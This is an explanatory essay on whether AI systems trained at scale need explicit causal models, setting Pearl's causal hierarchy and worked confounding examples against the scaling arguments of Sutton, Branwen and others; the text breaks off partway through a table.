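# Does AI trained at scale need explicit causal models? The scaling proponents' case and the replies

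## What a causal model is and what scaling proponents deny

A causal model describes what causes what and shows how outcomes would change if somebody deliberately altered one of the causes. A record that rain and open umbrellas tend to occur on the same days becomes a very small causal model only once we add that rain makes people open umbrellas and that opening umbrellas does not make it rain.

AI researchers disagree about whether designers need to build such models into AI systems. Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and their designers do not usually give them a diagram of causes. Many researchers credit the progress of these systems to scale, meaning bigger networks, more data and more computation. They expect a network to learn cause and effect from its data, as it learns grammar and geography.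 The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, and others in his field reply that some causal facts cannot be inferred from passively collected data, however much there is. Part of the disagreement is about AI, and part comes from the phrase "causal model", which people use both for a diagram that someone draws and for whatever a trained network may have learned about cause and effect.

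### Three levels of causal question

*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Association concerns what we can infer about one variable from observing another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which a shop can establish by counting receipts. Association is written P(y|x), the probability that Y takes the value y among the cases where X happened to take the value x.

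Intervention concerns what happens when someone acts. Suppose the shop wonders what will happen if it doubles a price. Its records may include weeks at the doubled price, but something else, such as a shortage, was probably happening in those weeks, and customers may react differently when the price rises only because the shop decided to raise it. Pearl writes the quantity the shop wants as P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets X to x from outside. The "do" distinguishes this from P(y|x), the probability of y when X is observed to be x without anyone setting it from outside.

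Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. For example, if someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? A clinical trial can establish that aspirin helps most people, but nobody can observe what would have happened to this person without it.

Anyone who can answer the counterfactual questions about a system can also answer the interventional ones, and from those the associational ones. Pearl holds that answers at a lower level can't give answers at a higher one without causal information from another source. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues call the associational level seeing, the interventional level doing and the counterfactual level imagining. They place ordinary machine learning from fixed data at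 the level of seeing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives rewards, at the level of doing.

### Shorts and ice cream

A small example illustrates the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose sunshine (Z) makes people wear shorts (X) and buy ice cream (Y). Sunshine is then a confounder, a common cause that makes the two vary together even though neither affects the other.

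Say that half of all days are sunny, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. On a sunny day a person wears shorts with probability 0.8, and on a cloudy day with probability 0.2. The chance of buying ice cream is 0.90 in sun and 0.25 otherwise, whatever the person is wearing. (The example and the two purchase rates come from the AI safety literature; the other figures are purely illustrative.) Over 1,000 days, one person's behaviour looks like this:

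| Weather | Days in shorts | Ice creams on those days | Days without shorts | Ice creams on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny (500 days) | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Cloudy (500 days) | 100 | 25 | 400 | 100 |
| All days | 500 | 385 | 500 | 190 |

An observer who sees only clothes and purchases gets P(Y=1|X=1) = 385/500 = 0.77 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 190/500 = 0.38. People wearing shorts are about twice as likely to buy an ice cream as people who aren't, so an ice cream seller can reasonably use shorts to predict a sale.

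Now suppose the seller tries to raise sales by putting everyone in shorts every day. The sun still shines on 500 days out of 1,000, so sales come to 500 × 0.90 + 500 × 0.25 = 575. If the seller instead stops everyone from wearing shorts, sales are again 575. Since P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.575, shorts have no effect on sales, despite the observed gap of 0.39.

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the weather. Of the days on which people chose shorts, 80% were sunny, which gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. Of the days on which the seller imposed shorts, only 50% were, because an imposed pair of shorts is no evidence about the sky. Pearl's general formula for a case with one recorded confounder does the same reweighting:

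P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

In words, we work out the purchase rate separately for each kind of weather, then average the rates, weighting each by how common that weather is overall rather than among people who wear shorts.

Using the formula requires the weather column and the knowledge that weather is a common cause of wearing shorts and buying ice cream. The table does not contain that knowledge. If the column were labeled "went to the beach" instead of "sunny", and wearing shorts led people to go to the beach, where the ice cream stands are, every number in the table could stay the same. But handing out shorts would then raise the purchase rate from 0.38 to 0.77, while the formula, applied to the beach column, would wrongly give an effect of zero. A causal model specifies whether the column is a common cause, like weather, or a result of wearing shorts, like going to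 the beach.

Bareinboim and colleagues give the standard formal version, the structural causal model. It consists of the variables of interest, background factors from outside the model, a probability distribution over those factors, and a function for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and the background factors that affect it. In the sunshine story, Z depends only on background factors, X depends on Z and whatever else influences a person's choice of clothes, and Y depends on Z and whatever else influences appetite. Computing the result of do(X=1) means replacing the function for X with the constant 1 and leaving everything else unchanged.

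The same model can answer counterfactual questions, such as whether someone who wore shorts and bought an ice cream yesterday would still have bought it if they had worn trousers. To find out, we keep yesterday's weather and appetite fixed, change only the clothes, and recompute. Clothing (X) does not appear in the function for buying ice cream (Y), so under the model the answer is yes with certainty. The earlier figure of 0.575 was the probability of a purchase on a day about which we know nothing.

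Suppose a second town is cloudier, with P(Z=1) = 0.1, but people there behave the same way in each kind of weather. Over 1,000 days, a person wears shorts on 80 sunny days and 180 cloudy ones, and buys 72 + 45 = 117 ice creams on those 260 days, so P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.45. A forecaster who learned the figure 0.77 in the first town and used it here would be badly wrong. This is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. The effect of shorts is still zero, because the purchase rate is 0.315 whether the seller imposes shorts or bans them. Someone with the causal model needs only one new number, the share of sunny days, to get all of this right.

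The forecaster failed because the data left out the weather, so the failure isn't a fault of prediction in general. A forecaster who also had the weather would do well in both towns, because once the weather is known, shorts carry no further information about ice cream. One disagreement between the two camps is how often the data used to train large AI systems include a variable like the weather.

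### Explicit and implicit causal models

An explicit causal model is a causal graph or a set of equations that designers build into a system or require it to use. Pearl describes a system of this kind, which he calls an inference engine. A person supplies a question, some data and a graph of their assumptions. The engine works out a formula that answers the question if the assumptions hold, then applies it to the data. If the assumptions and the kind of data available cannot settle the question, the engine stops and reports failure. Anyone who doubts the answer can look at the graph and dispute a particular arrow.

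An implicit causal model is causal knowledge that a trained network has acquired without any part designed to hold it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, observe that recent systems cope with a wide range of tasks although they "do not explicitly learn or reason on causal models". Since such a system has no component labelled "sun", Richens and Everitt look for the model in its behaviour. If someone could reconstruct the causal model from the system's choices across many altered versions of its environment, then the choices contain the same information as the model. For the ice cream seller, that would mean asking for stocking decisions in sunny and cloudy towns, with free shorts and with a shorts ban. If all the decisions are right, we can work out the arrows from them.

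A few right answers would not be enough to show that a system has a causal model. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl about ChatGPT. Pearl granted that text can carry causal information and that the program had eventually solved one of his test puzzles. But he denied that it had a causal model, because he expected it to need fresh prompting on any other puzzle with the same structure. His standard is sensible whether or not he was right about ChatGPT, because reciting that shorts do not cause ice cream is easier than using that fact in a new town.

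The literature on AI agents uses a related term, "world model", in several ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves to each possible next state, given its current state and the agent's action. In the fully observed environments they study, this is a causal model of the effects of the agent's own actions, since it gives the result of taking each one, but it does not by itself answer counterfactual questions.

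Some designs fall between explicit and implicit. Engineers can reserve a component of an agent for a model that predicts the environment, while training determines which causes the model contains.

### The parties

The most cited texts on the side of scale contain little about causation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher, draws advice for AI designers from the history of the field. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, measured scaling laws, which are formulas that give a network's prediction error as a function of its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The essayist Gwern Branwen drew much broader conclusions from such results in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared.

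Pearl is the best-known critic. In *Causal Inference (CI)*, a review of the year in his field, Pearl (2023) stood by his view that a system could never acquire causal reasoning by fitting data. Elias Bareinboim, Thomas Icard and their co-authors work out formally what cannot be determined from each level's data.

Other researchers are harder to assign to a camp. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and their colleagues at Google DeepMind prove theorems about what a sufficiently capable agent must have learned, however its designers built it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends one of these theorems to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma test language models on causal questions and discuss their work in Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*.

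### Three claims that are easy to run together

"AI does not need causal models" can mean at least three things.

The design claim is that designers need not build causal models into AI systems. Sutton comes close to asserting this. He wants designers to build in only general methods for discovering structure, and to leave out their own ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He doesn't list causality, though it seems a fair extension of his list.

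The emergence claim is that a general learner given enough varied data acquires an implicit causal model. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asserts this outright, and includes "learning causal reasoning & logic" in what large networks will end up doing when the data are rich enough. Kaplan and colleagues make neither claim. They report how prediction error falls with scale, and others infer causal knowledge from the lower error.

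The dispensability claim is that a system can be generally competent without any causal model, even an implicit one. Hardly anybody defends this claim. For an opposing view, Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without learned representations of it. But even Brooks may not have held it, since on their account he was arguing against explicit representations, and an agent without those might still have an implicit model.

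An objection to one of these claims is not always an objection to the other. Pearl calls the understanding of cause and effect a necessary ingredient of human-level intelligence. If he is right, the dispensability claim is false, but Branwen can fully agree with him on this. Pearl also concludes that engineers must equip machines with causal diagrams and the logic that goes with them. That conclusion needs another premise, that machines will not acquire this understanding through training. His disagreement with the scaling proponents is about this premise, which contradicts the emergence claim.

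The design claim also does not follow from the emergence claim. A network might need far more data than any hospital has to learn an implicit causal model of medicine, or it might learn one that is right about common drugs and wrong about rare ones. In either case, a graph drawn by pharmacologists would still be worth building in.

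## The case from AI history, scaling laws and text prediction

### Seventy years of examples

The oldest argument for leaving causal models out of AI systems is historical. Sutton observes that researchers have kept trying to make machines clever by giving them human knowledge, and that simpler methods with more computing power have repeatedly outperformed the systems they built. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, working through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture what people understand about the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, with the help of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and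 the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that searched for edges and simple solid shapes, but now use neural networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton sees the same four steps each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This helps in the short term and they enjoy it, but later progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may hold the system back. Finally, someone makes a breakthrough by doing the opposite and putting more and more computation into search and learning. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use much more of it eventually overtakes one that can't. Sutton therefore wants designers to build in only methods of discovery. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, granted that the examples were good.

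None of the four cases involves learning cause and effect from passive records. This weakens the argument that hand-drawn causal graphs might turn out to be a waste of effort because human knowledge about chess and phonemes did. A program that searches through chess moves needs a way to work out what position each move leads to, and programmers supplied it as the rules. The rules are an exact model of what every available action does, so in chess and Go people had already solved the causal part of the problem by hand. Speech and vision systems mostly don't face a causal problem. A program that turns sound into words has to match words with sounds, which is association, and it isn't used to predict the effect of changing something.

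A later case, MuZero, supports Sutton better. This DeepMind program, which Branwen mentions in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, learned its own model for planning moves instead of getting one from its programmers. But MuZero learned from the results of moves it chose itself, and it could try as many as it needed. It is evidence that a system can learn the effects of actions by acting, which few people in this dispute doubt.

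Sutton also accepts some built-in human knowledge, including the use of convolution in modern vision networks. In convolution, a network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, which assumes that a cat looks the same on the left of a picture as on the right. That assumption is a symmetry, and symmetries are on his list of things to leave out. One way to reconcile his list with his acceptance of convolution is to allow assumptions that hold nearly everywhere and forbid those that describe a particular domain. On that reading, the lesson counts against an engineer who draws an arrow from weather to ice cream, but much less against one who builds in a general method for working out arrows from data, or just the distinction between setting a variable and observing it. Sutton's list doesn't include causality, so his essay doesn't settle whether this reading is right.

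In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold for the next seventy years. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he added that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, though they have in practice. He guesses that this is because researchers get attached to the knowledge they put in. The lesson is therefore advice about long-term research strategy. Its second step, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, supports using explicit causal models when someone needs an answer soon, such as a hospital choosing between two drugs this year.

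### What the scaling curves measure

Sutton doesn't quantify how much scale improves performance, but the scaling laws do. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.11 nats when p is 0.9. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

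Kaplan and colleagues averaged this loss over web text that they had kept out of training. They found that it falls as a power of the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network), the number of training tokens D and the computation C:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on how one cuts the text into tokens. Each formula applies when the other factors aren't holding the model back. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076) = 0.84, a reduction of 16%. The same sum for all three gives:

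| What grows | Exponent | Tenfold growth multiplies the loss by | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.050 | 0.89 | about 1 million times |

The improvements are slow but very regular. The pattern held while the networks grew about a millionfold, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from it at the largest sizes. A laboratory can therefore estimate, before training a model, how well it will predict text.

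The loss is an average over text much like the training text, and it doesn't measure causal knowledge. The weather story and the beach story about shorts and ice cream fit the same sales records, so a forecaster who believes one has the same loss as one who believes the other.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their networks on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell in parallel. This shows generalization, but of a mild sort, because all these texts are about the same world, and nobody had changed how that world works between one collection and the next. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks. They compared their smooth curves to the curve of economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

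They found that the type of network matters, although depth and width made little difference for a network of a given size. LSTMs are an older type that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. On the early tokens of a passage, LSTMs kept up with Transformers, the design behind most current language models, but they fell behind on later tokens.

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, has since gone further, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This counts against the view that progress just means bigger networks. But it does little to weaken the claim that designers can leave causal models out, because an algorithmic improvement can be a faster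 training method or a better way of using data that assumes nothing about causes. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI does need fancy algorithms, as long as they get better with more computation.

### The last fractions of a bit

The step from a falling loss to causal knowledge needs a further argument, which Branwen gives in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. People rely on causality, logic and the permanence of objects when they write, so their text contains traces of all three. A network trained to predict text first learns whatever reduces its error most. Branwen measures this error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how common the letters and spaces are reduces it to around 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7 on the same task, and by that level the remaining errors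 are in places where a good prediction requires understanding. For example, a model might predict that ice cream put in a freezer will "melt". Branwen argues that a network has to learn how the world works to remove every error of this kind.

Branwen expects a network to learn general methods rather than memorize its training text, and he uses addition to explain why. A network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so at first memorizing works better. But the web contains far too many sums to store, and eventually the general method takes less space than memorizing them. By the same reasoning, a network that has to predict stories about ice cream, frozen peas and burst pipes does better by learning a little about cold than by memorizing thousands of separate sentences.

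Some made-up numbers illustrate the strength of this incentive. Suppose a million characters of text contain ten places where the next word depends on knowing what freezers do, and a network without that knowledge loses one extra bit at each. Learning about freezers would then lower its average loss by 0.00001 bits per character, too little to see on a scaling curve. Over ten trillion characters of training text, though, the saving comes to 100 million bits, which gives training a signal to learn from. A network could therefore acquire the knowledge without any visible change in its loss, but its loss could also keep falling for a long time without it. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, expects a long wait, since memorized facts reduce the loss a lot and good reasoning helps only rarely.

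*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the argument "logically impeccable", but Branwen admits that it had always felt to him like a magic trick. He also thought that learning the subtle things might require more text than exists. The networks might have to be impossibly large, he thought, or might have the wrong design for abstract thought, or might go on absorbing facts forever without learning anything deeper.

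The scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much a network can learn from text. Extended far enough, the law for computation predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The two cross at about 1.7 nats per token, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a network at that point may have extracted all the reliable information in text. Their tokens average 4.3 characters, so this is about 0.57 bits per character, close to Branwen's figure of 0.7 for people. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the crossing point is highly uncertain, and the figures for networks and people come from different kinds of text. Still, the comparison suggests that text doesn't run out of information until a network predicts it about as well as a person does.

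GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that his doubts were mostly wrong. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. This is weaker confirmation than it looks. Branwen knows of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, or who can tell what the next drop in loss will bring. The scaling laws made a risky prediction about the loss, and it came true, but the idea that abilities emerge as the loss falls made no such prediction about any particular ability. It would have been just as consistent with GPT-3 learning sonnets and failing at arithmetic.

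*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* makes a long list of predictions, on video, robotics, tabular data and much else, but none about causal reasoning. The closest may be the one about adversarial robustness, a network's ability to withstand small changes made to an image to fool it. Branwen expected the largest vision models to achieve this without special research. He later graded the predictions himself, and in 2025 he marked this one "not yet proven".

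Leaders of AI laboratories have made the same argument more briefly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The reality he described was mostly psychological. When Patel asked how a system that imitates people could surpass them, Sutskever answered that a good enough predictor would work out people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and could then guess what somebody wiser than any of them would do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's current chief scientist, describes most AI methods as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

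It matters whether the reality behind the text is the freezer or the writer. A perfect predictor of medical text would expect bleeding to relieve a fever in an eighteenth-century book, because that is what those books claim, and would expect the opposite in a modern journal. Training rewards the predictor for recognizing who is writing, whether or not the writer is right. Branwen answers that "truth is one and error many", so the truth is what keeps predicting well. I accept that for freezers, on which nearly all writers agree.

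 It is less convincing for diet or economic policy, where large numbers of people make the same mistakes.

### Learning from actions

Newer versions of the scaling argument rest on reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that he holds the same hypothesis as in 2017. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable. Text prediction is one such objective and reinforcement learning is another. Amodei reports that reinforcement learning now shows the same regular gains, with scores on mathematics contests, for example, rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.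 He particularly stresses breadth. He recalls that OpenAI's GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of writing, generalized poorly, and that GPT-2 did better after training on a wide range of text from the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as it expands from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

Reinforcement learning substantially changes the argument, because an agent that edits a program, runs it and sees it crash has intervened on the program. The objection to passive data therefore doesn't apply to this part of its training. However, the agent directly learns what edits do to software, and whether that helps with medicine depends on how well it generalizes. One of Amodei's examples of generalization is that GPT-2, given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. That is impressive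 for a text predictor, but it is association, so it wouldn't tell an owner whether building another room would raise the price. Amodei is still uncertain about tasks where the answer is hard to check, such as making a scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

Sutskever had become more doubtful about scale. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He expected the data for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to run out, and he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He worried most that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student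 who did very well after 100 hours.

Pretraining has since held up better than these remarks might suggest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures plot loss against release date, so they don't show whether scale or research produced the acceleration, and Kaplan's remark about algorithms makes research a plausible candidate. They also don't measure how well models perform outside their training data, which was Sutskever's concern and is where causal knowledge should help most.

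Sutskever pointed out to Patel that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution had no chance to prepare them for either. He inferred that people have a better way of learning, and that this matters more than any complicated inborn knowledge. He wasn't asking for more built-in knowledge, so someone can accept his argument and still think that designers should leave causal models out.

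Sutton is more critical of learning from text, even though many people cite his essay in support of language models. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said they mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They went a long way by applying huge amounts of computation to the internet, but he expects their reliance on what people have written to hold them back.

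Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is too sharp. In a computer's log or a laboratory notebook, the next words depend on what the machine or the experiment did, so predicting them means predicting an outcome. Patel objected that a language model can also predict how a user will reply. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user replies differently, and won't change as a result. But this is an objection to the model's inability to learn after training. A network with that limitation may still have a model of the world, even though it can't correct it.

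Sutton instead wants something close to a causal model. He told Patel that an agent needs a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that keeps track of the current situation, and a "transition model of the world", which is its belief about what will follow from its actions. Designers include a place for the transition model, but the agent learns the contents by acting and seeing what happens. In Pearl's terms, the agent can use the transition model to answer questions about intervention, at least about its own actions. Sutton therefore agrees with Branwen that people shouldn't write the causal knowledge in, but disagrees with him about whether a system can get it from text.

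Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that when engineers write the simulator an agent trains in, any mistakes in it remain until a person notices them, whereas an agent that learns its own simulator can correct it from experience. Hand-drawn causal graphs have the same problem as hand-written simulators. But an agent can only correct what it can test. Nobody would let one experiment on people to test whether a drug harms unborn children, so for questions like that it has to work from records of what people happened to take.

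## What mathematics says about learning causes from data

Data collected without an experiment, such as records of what people happened to take, can leave the direction of cause and effect undetermined, no matter how much data there is. This can happen with only two variables.

### Two causal models for the same records

In *Turing Award Winner*, an interview with the podcaster Peterman, Pearl used the example of a barometer. Air pressure moves the needle, not the other way round, but an equation linking the two works equally well in both directions. A robot with only the equation might adjust the barometer to try to change tomorrow's weather.

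Suppose someone compares a cheap barometer with an accurate pressure sensor for 100 days (the figures are invented):

| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 27 days | 3 days |
| Pressure high | 7 days | 63 days |

In one causal model, the pressure causes the needle's reading. The pressure is low on 30% of days, and the needle reads low on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. In a rival model, the needle's reading causes the pressure. The needle reads low on 34% of days, and the pressure is low on 79% of those days and 5% of the others. Apart from rounding, both models reproduce the table, and they would fit a million days of such records equally well. But they predict different results if somebody holds the needle down every day. In the first model the pressure is still low on 30% of days, and in the second it is low on 79%.

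Bareinboim and his colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, knowing all the associational facts isn't enough to answer every interventional question, and knowing all the interventional facts isn't enough to answer every counterfactual one. "Almost every" means that a model whose numbers were drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

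A drug trial illustrates the step from intervention to counterfactuals. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, or half of all patients may recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. The trial would have the same result in both cases, however many patients it included. Yet a treated patient who recovered would also have recovered without the drug in the first case, but not in the second.

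The theorem applies to a learner that has only the data. Richens and Everitt point out that extra assumptions can sometimes settle the direction of causation. For example, if the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually won't fit the data with cause and effect swapped. Neural networks come with assumptions too, because their design and training favour some patterns over others. The theorem doesn't cover whether those assumptions favour true causes. It rules out answering every causal question from passive data, but such data may still answer some.

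### More data with a hidden confounder

The obvious remedy is to collect data from more places. In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that this doesn't work if a confounder is missing from the data and nothing marks which place each record came from. In the ice cream example, a forecaster who can't see the weather ends up with an average of the sunny and cloudy purchase rates:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) P(Z=z | X=1)

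Weighting by P(Z=z) instead would give P(Y=1|do(X=1)) and would wrongly suggest that a forecast works in any town with the same climate. The forecast would fail in an equally sunny town where a rule makes everyone wear shorts, because shorts there are not evidence of sun.

If we pool equal numbers of days from the original town and the cloudier one, people bought 502 ice creams on 760 days in shorts. That rate of 0.66 is too low for the first town (0.77) and too high for the second (0.45). More days from the same towns would only make the 0.66 more precise, and adding a third town would only change it. A column naming the town would correct the forecasts, but it still wouldn't show that handing out shorts does nothing for ice cream sales, because people in shorts do buy more ice cream within each town.

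The danger grows when someone uses a predictor to make decisions, because the decisions change the conditions it learned in. Language models can run into this problem with their own output. In training, the earlier words in a medical note came from a doctor who had examined the patient. If a model guesses a diagnosis and then continues the note as though a doctor had made the diagnosis, it treats its own guess as evidence about the patient.

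Defenders of scale answer that a network can infer the missing variable. People who mention shorts also mention sunscreen and sunglasses, and a network can represent whatever makes these vary together. Web addresses and place names may substitute for the missing town column. Statisticians do recover hidden variables from such clues, but they have to assume that nothing else connects the clues, which is already a claim about causes. A network trained on fixed data also can't run a test to check its guess. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he couldn't see, but he did it by choosing which pea plants to cross.

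I find the argument from compression more persuasive. On this view, false causes are shallow patterns, and a network that has to fit more and more data into limited space will eventually discard them. In the barometer example, this fails for a single region because both models need three numbers. But suppose a second region has low pressure on 60% of days and the same kind of barometer. The model with pressure as the cause changes only one number, so it covers both regions with four, while the model with the needle as the cause changes all three (to 58%, 93% and 14%) and needs six. A learner that prefers short descriptions would therefore find the right causal direction without anyone touching the needle.

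So varied data can help if the learner can tell the regions apart and the barometer works the same way in both. This is a reason to expect training at scale to produce some causal knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a network with enough capacity can store all six numbers. A good predictor also shouldn't discard the false pattern altogether, since shorts remain a useful clue unless someone intervenes by handing them out.

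### Pearl and the causal facts in text

Language models also learn from sentences that state causal facts. A report of a randomized trial gives an estimate of P(Y|do(X)), and a textbook may say that the moon causes tides. Most people learn science this way and run hardly any controlled experiments of their own. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't limit such a reader to answering associational questions, because the text already contains answers from the higher levels.

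Pearl accepted this only after ChatGPT appeared. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Mackenzie had placed machine learning on the lowest level of the causal hierarchy and held that computers couldn't correctly answer questions about interventions, let alone counterfactuals. In 2023 he said that he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he hadn't allowed for training text that itself contained causal information. He had tested ChatGPT with a puzzle about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at a signal, asking whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT first replied that it is dangerous to shoot people, but after some prompting it explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl graded this answer A+. He concluded that the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore" when the data is text.

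He has since told the podcaster Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), that language models summarize world models that people have written down, rather than discovering them from data. For example, their input on the effects of a treatment is what doctors wrote after interpreting the hospital's records, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. He explained to Peterman that language models don't violate the hierarchy, because their input already includes information from the higher levels, although it carries the biases of the people who wrote it. This account is better than his 2023 one because it leaves the theorem intact and corrects only his assumption about what the training data contain.

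Pearl still denies that scale will be enough. He proposes a test in which the system has to work as an automated scientist. It gets raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run, but no articles. He expects language models to fail. The test would prove little without the experiments, since Pearl acknowledges that a physician with only raw data has the same difficulty. But a system that runs experiments is no longer learning passively. Pearl said "Sure" when Peterman asked whether robots that ran experiments and fed the results to a language model could supply some of the missing piece.

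He thinks learning from actions achieves less than this suggests. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning had reached "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn which of two moves works better by playing many games, but in his view it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the result of combining two actions. That is true of a program that keeps a separate score for each action, but it is too strong for programs that generalize, such as modern chess programs, which routinely evaluate moves in positions they have never encountered.

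One of Pearl's older arguments helps the scaling proponents. He used to say that faking intelligence amounts to having it, because the number of possible causal questions grows so fast with the number of variables that nobody could store all the answers. He now says language models get around this by taking the answers from people. But they can do so only where people have written an answer down. His old argument still applies to the remaining questions, and it closely resembles Branwen's argument about addition, that a general method eventually takes less space than a list of answers.

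### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt suppose that an agent already copes well with a changing environment, and ask what it must have learned.

The environment is a set of variables, including all their common causes, though the agent need not observe every variable. The agent makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its values or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent is told what changed and must decide without retraining. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable average score and its own. A regret bound δ means that its regret is at most δ after any of these changes.

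Theorem 1 covers a perfect agent, with δ = 0. For almost every problem in which no single decision is best in all environments, the agent's choices across all the changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its score. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable might affect how widely the score varies but never its average, so the best decision would not depend on it.

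The barometer makes the recovery easy to follow. Suppose an agent bets on whether the needle will read low and earns one point if it is right. We can't look inside the agent, so we announce changes and watch the bets. With probability q, somebody will force the pressure low in a sealed chamber, and otherwise somebody will pin the needle high. The agent bets on "high" when q is small and on "low" when q is close to 1. A perfect agent switches where the chance of a low needle is exactly one half. If it switches at q = 0.556, then 0.556 × p = 0.5, where p is the chance of a low needle under forced low pressure, so p = 0.9. Two more experiments of this kind complete the picture:

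| Change, with probability q | Otherwise | Agent switches at q = | Chance of a low needle under the change |
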